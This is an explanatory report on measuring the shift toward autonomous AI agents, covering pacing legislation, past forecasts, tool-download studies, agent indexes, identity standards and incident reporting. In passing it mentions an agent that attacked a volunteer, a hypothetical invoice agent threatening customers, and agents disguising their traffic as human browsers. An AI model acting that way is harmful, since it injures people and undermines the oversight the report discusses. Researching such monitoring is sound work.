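In one of Anthropic's scenarios for AI self-improvement, only computing power limits the pace. The Decoder reports that the company is least certain in this scenario that anyone can keep AI aligned with human intentions, and that it wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation to slow development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he opposes a general pause. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Laboratories would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

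Waiting to use a new model might delay progress by less than the length of the wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory needs six months to build a successor with the new model's help, and that the old model works two-thirds as fast. During a three-month wait, the laboratory would complete two months' worth of the work with the old model. The rest would take four months with the new one, for a total of seven, so the rule would delay the successor by one month. The delay would be longer if the new model were far better than the old one, which is also when a delay would matter most.

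OpenAI's experience in August also suggests that a rule covering only the strongest models may redirect research more than it slows it. When OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments, Astra-class experiments lost 59.2% of their computing power within a week, but other models gained enough to offset about 85% of the loss. OpenAI interprets this as substitution and concludes that debates about pacing should consider where restricted computing power goes. Research on weaker models may also carry less risk, however.

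Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, since the leading companies could afford evaluators more easily than a new rival. But Anthropic would also have to accept limits on the work it considers central to its future.

Pacing mainly affects research inside laboratories. It would not stop a business from letting an existing agent run unsupervised or all night. If there is a large deployment overhang, delegation could keep growing for years on models that have stopped improving. People would at least have more time to learn how to supervise them.

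### How earlier predictions turned out

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his essay *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did arrive in software, but elsewhere the prediction was too early. Companies in general were trying agents out in 2025, and most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed that year took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Even at OpenAI, lawyers and recruiters still hardly used Codex in January 2026.

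*AI 2027* forecast the same period more accurately. It predicted that the personal assistants of mid-2025 would be impressive but too unreliable to be widely adopted, while specialised coding agents would have begun to change their users' professions. The forecast was good partly because it treated different kinds of agents separately instead of assuming they would all succeed or fail at once.

Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen across the world's programmers, and Anthropic did not announce until 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of autonomy. Google DeepMind's figures show that AI can write most of a company's code while people still steer or contribute to nearly nine in ten changes.

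Of the dated promises, OpenAI's forecast of a research intern has the best record. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported a target of September 2026, and the company announced on 6 September that it had met it. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in October its agents finished, unaided, only 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The announcement and the October result can both be true, because the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. OpenAI also chose the definition and judged the result itself.

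Other forecasts were too low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. METR's lowest estimates are compatible with Greenblatt's range, so his error may be smaller than it looks.

The optimists mostly underestimated how long organizations take to change, and the cautious forecasters underestimated how quickly AI companies could start using their own models. Both groups made these mistakes because they expected adoption to happen at the same pace everywhere. Many predictions were also too vague to judge. "Agents join the workforce" can count as a success if one programmer uses an agent, or as a failure if most offices don't. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is somewhat easier to judge. Harvey describes it as AI that can handle entire research projects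 autonomously, so it should count as met only if the system also decides which experiments to run and when to abandon an idea.

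## How the shift can be monitored

Measuring whether AI use is becoming more autonomous requires counting the same things the same way for several years. Most evidence so far comes from separate studies by AI companies, which have changed their products, classifiers or samples between studies. Some sources could support a regular count, but none covers everything that matters.

### Five indicators

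The table covers initiative, autonomy, action space, stakes (how much harm a mistake could do) and oversight (how well people check the work).

| Property | What to count | Who holds the data | How early it warns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Share of finished tasks that began without a fresh request | Companies that run agents | Months ahead, if people try this on minor jobs first | Routine checks that find nothing can swamp the count |
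| Autonomy | How often a person steps in per task, for similar tasks and equally experienced users | Companies that run agents | Weeks after habits change | A new mix of users or tasks can look like a change in habits |
| Action space | Tools that can change something, and how often agents use them | Software registries (downloads), AI companies (use) | Four to eight months ahead in one case | People install tools they never use |
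| Stakes | Share of tasks with a costly or irreversible step | Banks and businesses that use agents | Hardly at all, since the risk is already there | Tests can look like real actions |
| Oversight | Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | Employers | Before a serious mistake, if employers test regularly | Reviewers may take more care when they expect a test |

Only the lead time of four to eight months comes from data, and the others are judgements. An unofficial tool that connected agents to Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. According to Stein, Anthropic built one into its chatbot in April 2025 and OpenAI did so that August.

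The definition of a task matters most when measuring initiative. If the shop owner's agent wakes 144 times a day and sends one reminder, counting wake-ups gives 144 self-started runs, while counting finished tasks gives one. Approval rates are an ambiguous measure of oversight, because a 99% rate could mean that the agent is very good or that nobody is reading its work. Planting errors in the work and checking whether reviewers catch them can distinguish the two.

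### Counting 177,436 tools

Action space is the easiest thing for outsiders to measure, because many developers publish the tools they build for agents. Stein's study covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the shared standard for connecting agents to software. Developers package these tools in small programs called servers. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark), then added servers from a public registry called Smithery and two popular lists.

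This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, then used a Claude model to filter out entries that weren't real servers, such as pages of documentation. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

The model then classified each tool by what it lets an agent do. Perception tools read data, such as concert listings, reasoning tools analyse information, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending cryptocurrency. The model also classified each server as narrow-purpose if it connects to something limited, such as one company's service, or general-purpose if it gives access to something broad, such as the web or a whole computer.

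People with advanced degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched the model's 81% of the time for perception, reasoning and action, but only 72% of the time for narrow or general purpose.

Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software. Download data existed for 3,854 of the servers.

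| Measure | Start of series | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies' servers | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers written with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Tools for controlling a browser or computer accounted for most of the rise in action tools. These tools make it harder to restrict what an agent can do. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious use and risk, but an agent with a browser can download either a file its user needs or malware.

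However, download counts do not measure how often agents use a server. A programmer who sets up a fresh virtual machine every morning may install the same server 20 times in a month without her agent ever using it. The data also leave out servers that run remotely and most connectors built into chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mainly show what developers are trying out.

Stein's measure of tool use is also uncertain because it counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has 15 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages, each download adds 15 uses of action tools and five of perception tools, even if the agent only reads. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install software that can act, but weak evidence of how often agents act.

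Stein identified AI-written servers by the traces that coding agents leave in GitHub projects, but code copied from a chat window leaves no such traces. Stein also ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the documentation of 197 projects. It flagged 85, and the search for traces had found only 24 of those. The 62% figure may therefore be too low. But the rise from 6% may also be overstated, because a programmer who switches from pasting chatbot code to using Claude Code starts leaving traces even if AI writes no more of her code than before.

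If agents start building their own tools as they need them, the number of public tools could fall while the range of actions agents can take grows. Stein acknowledges that the method would then stop being useful.

### A trial with financial authorities

The UK AI Security Institute, where Stein works, tried out this kind of monitoring with the country's financial authorities, including the Bank of England. Regulators worry that agents could make payments that are hard to reverse, or that many agents could withdraw money at once and cause a bank run.

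The number of public servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown roughly in line with tools overall. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools.

A count like this can help a regulator decide which firms to interview or ask for data. It can't show how much money agents move, which only banks and payment companies can see. Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions and whether they tend to trade in the same direction at the same time.

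The occupation a tool is for is also a poor guide to its stakes. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations mostly support the less consequential parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

### Instructions that people publish

As general-purpose tools spread, it becomes harder to tell what agents do from a list of tools, because the same browser tool can book a flight or file a tax return. Stein suggests tracking skills instead. Skills are saved instructions for recurring jobs, and Codex users have also started using them.

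Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, analysed a collection of 3.8 million skill files that people had published on GitHub by July 2026. They kept about 888,000 that were in English, related to work and detailed enough to use. They then used software to measure how similar each skill's description was to some 18,000 tasks in a US government database of occupations. This produced an index of how closely published skills match the work of each occupation.

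The index follows measures of what AI can technically do more closely than measures of what people use chatbots for. Among occupations that require at least a master's degree, the index falls as pay rises. Lee and colleagues suggest that the better-paid jobs may involve more work that is hard to specify in advance, or that the professionals in them may have more freedom to decide how fast they automate.

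Writing a skill takes more commitment than asking a chatbot a question, so these files are better evidence of delegation than chat records. Still, a published file doesn't show whether anyone runs it, and most people who publish these files are technically skilled early adopters. The index also measures occupations only relative to one another, so repeating it could show accountants catching up with programmers but would be less suited to showing whether both groups were delegating more.

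### An average that hides the change

A product's average can stay the same while all its users change their habits. Suppose that new users let the agent run without approvals in 20% of their sessions and experienced users in 40%, figures rounded from Anthropic's data on Claude Code. As long as each group accounts for half of all sessions, the average stays at 30%, even as new users gain experience and move from 20% to 40%.

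The product then becomes popular, and newcomers come to account for three-quarters of sessions. Meanwhile both groups become more permissive by five percentage points.

| | New users | Experienced users | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% of 50 sessions | 40% of 50 sessions | 30% of 100 sessions |
| After | 25% of 150 sessions | 45% of 50 sessions | 30% of 200 sessions |

The average is still 30% (0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 45%), so someone who saw only that number would conclude that nothing had changed. If the analyst applies the new rates to the original half-and-half mix, she gets 35%, which shows the change in habits.

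It is just as easy to mistake a rise in the average for a change in how people work. If growth stops and newcomers' share of sessions falls to a quarter, the average rises from 30% to 35% even though everyone works as before.

The right number depends on the question. The rates for each group show whether people are becoming more permissive. The total, which doubled in this example from 30 sessions to 60, shows how much unsupervised work agents are doing. A company's reports would be much easier to interpret if it published all three figures every quarter.

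### The AI Agent Index

Usage data show what people do with agents, but developers decide what the agents allow and record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, based on public information and correspondence with developers. It has 45 fields for each agent, including which actions need approval and whether users can stop the agent. The researchers did not test the agents.

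The 2025 AI Agent Index found no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety. For 12 of the 30 agents, it found either no way for users to monitor usage or only a notice when someone reached a limit. Four agents that can work autonomously had no documented way to stop them. An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, since a company may have one and not mention it. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

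The index also includes some of the limited public evidence on whether agents start work on their own initiative. On six business platforms, an agent can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and finish without a person taking part. HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, requires approval by default when a customer sets up an agent, but agents that start automatically can run without approval.

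If the AI Agent Index were repeated every year, it could show whether companies were selling agents that had more autonomy and required fewer approvals. It can't do that yet. According to its *Further Details*, only nine fields are unchanged from the 2024 edition, and the latest data describe the market on 31 December 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The index also includes only products that already have a fair amount of autonomy, so its average would be a poor measure of AI products in general.

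### Identifiers and activity logs

When an agent sends email from the shop owner's account, the message looks as if she sent it herself, so the email company can't count agents' messages unless something marks them. An agent identifier does this by showing that an agent is acting and, ideally, on whose behalf. An activity log records what started each job, which tools the agent used and whether anyone approved the result. With complete logs in a common format, researchers could calculate most of the indicators in the table directly.

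Few agents identify themselves reliably. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents had published, stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, and six made their traffic look like a person using Chrome. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against OpenAI's public key, which confirms that the request came from the agent but not that a person approved it.

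Developers have a reason not to identify their agents, because a website can block an agent it recognises. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant. That is a reasonable argument for giving the agent access, but a website's operator could allow access and still want the agent to identify itself.

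Work on standards is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In a later post that drew on the comments, NIST noted that identity systems have had many of the same problems for decades. By late October, the agency had got as far as general principles, which Booth (2026) presented in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

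The project won't initially deal with outside agents from untrusted sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It could therefore help a company track its own agents without helping a volunteer like Scott Shambaugh find out who runs the agent that attacked him.

Industry groups are also working on ways to identify AI agents. In March, the Coalition for Secure AI published a first version of its guidance for companies, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that organisations including the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passwordless login, are building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government has no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

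### Incident reports and legal duties

Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and METR's collection of agent cases, depend largely on what companies, researchers and journalists disclose, so they are better for learning how agents fail than for measuring a trend.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Both laws focus on severe harm or serious loss of control, so developers would probably not have to report an agent that wrongly deleted a small firm's files. Yet a rise in such minor cases would be an earlier sign than a severe incident that people were trusting agents too much.

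The AI Act also requires that people generally be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose this by default, and business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers.

Even a broad reporting duty works only if somebody knows enough to make the report. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that one company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may use it, and none of them sees the whole system. If the invoice agent starts threatening customers after an update, the complaints reach the shop owner, who may not know about the update, but not the developer, who does. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the agent primarily responsible, while giving its suppliers duties that match what they know and control. An incident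 report would then need details from several companies, which is another reason to have common identifiers and logs.

### Who gets to look inside

Governments have gained more access to models than to records of their use. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the resulting system amounts to licensing in practice. Bills before Congress would go further, and one draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026).

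Tests before release can't show how much autonomy people will give a model. Anthropic draws the same conclusion from its usage data and recommends that developers invest in monitoring after release. It also advises governments not to require human approval of every action, since that could slow people down without improving safety. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but its argument fits the evidence that people who have to approve every action stop reading the requests.

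Outside researchers have started to get usage data. The Stanford study of chatbot conversations was part of a 2026 pilot in which Anthropic also let METR and a group at Oxford write questions about its usage data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that METR received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. These came from the weeks around the release of a new model, so METR could compare use before and after. This comparison helps separate the effect of a model from the effect of how people deploy it, though a product feature released in the same week could still make the two effects hard to tell apart.

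The pilot also shows how a badly worded question can create a false trend. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't let the classifier answer "nothing", it will report a fault every time. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a poorly phrased question had produced misleading categories.

Privacy doesn't have to rule out this kind of access. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. But they linked one category to a popular open-source project, and in response Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users a category must contain. A higher minimum protects people but also keeps rare uses out of the published data, even if those uses are dangerous, such as a dozen people letting agents do something harmful.

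### What nobody can see

Because Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, it samples individual tool calls, which gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that makes 200 calls per job counts 100 times as much as one that makes two, even if the second is transferring money. Customers could attach a session number to each request, but they would have to agree to reveal more about how their products work. Anthropic suggests that AI companies work together on ways to link requests without exposing private data.

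AI companies choose whether to disclose how their own staff use AI. The AI Agent Index leaves out products that only a company's own staff can use, and Anthropic's research pilot covered only consumer accounts. Yet the staff of AI companies delegate more work to AI than almost anyone else. If one of these companies stopped publishing figures on its own research, outsiders could be unable to track the fastest change when it matters most.

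Providers receive no usage data from models that people run on their own computers. Stein's download counts include some of this activity, because self-hosted agents may install the same public tools as other agents, but the counts don't show which downloads came from self-hosted agents. Use outside the West is also harder to track. Half the downloads for which Stein had location data came from the United States, and PyPI, the registry that supplied those data, has mainly Western users, so heavy use of agents in China could go largely unnoticed.

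### Readings that would settle the question

A real shift would appear in several indicators at once. People would step in less often than equally experienced users did a year earlier on the same kinds of task, and the agents would succeed just as often. Agents would start a growing share of finished tasks without a request, and people would keep the agents that do this switched on after the first three months. Both changes would reach work outside software, including tasks with irreversible steps. Data from at least one source that doesn't sell agents, such as payment records from banks, would show the same trend.

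If people step in less but still start nearly every job, they are delegating longer tasks. If agents start more jobs but only prepare drafts, people still control what happens. Either would be a real change, but a smaller one than a shift to agents that both start work and finish it alone.

A general shift would look less likely if owners switched their always-on agents off again, or if nearly all the growth came from programmers and AI companies' own staff. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025 but that their use of agents "remains early". If surveys still showed early-stage agent use in late 2027, after two more years of better and cheaper models, organisations outside software would probably have reasons for holding back that better models don't remove.

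To learn whether models or deployment caused a shift, researchers need to see which changed first. If people step in less often within days of a new model's release, while settings and users stay the same, the model is the likely cause. Deployment is the likely cause if the drop comes after a company changes its default permissions but keeps the same model.

Whoever runs the count should decide in advance how large a change would matter. If the five indicators moved randomly and independently, each with an even chance of rising in a given year, the chance that at least one rose would be 97%, and the chance that all five did would be 3%. Someone who chose an indicator after seeing the results could therefore almost always report a shift towards autonomy.
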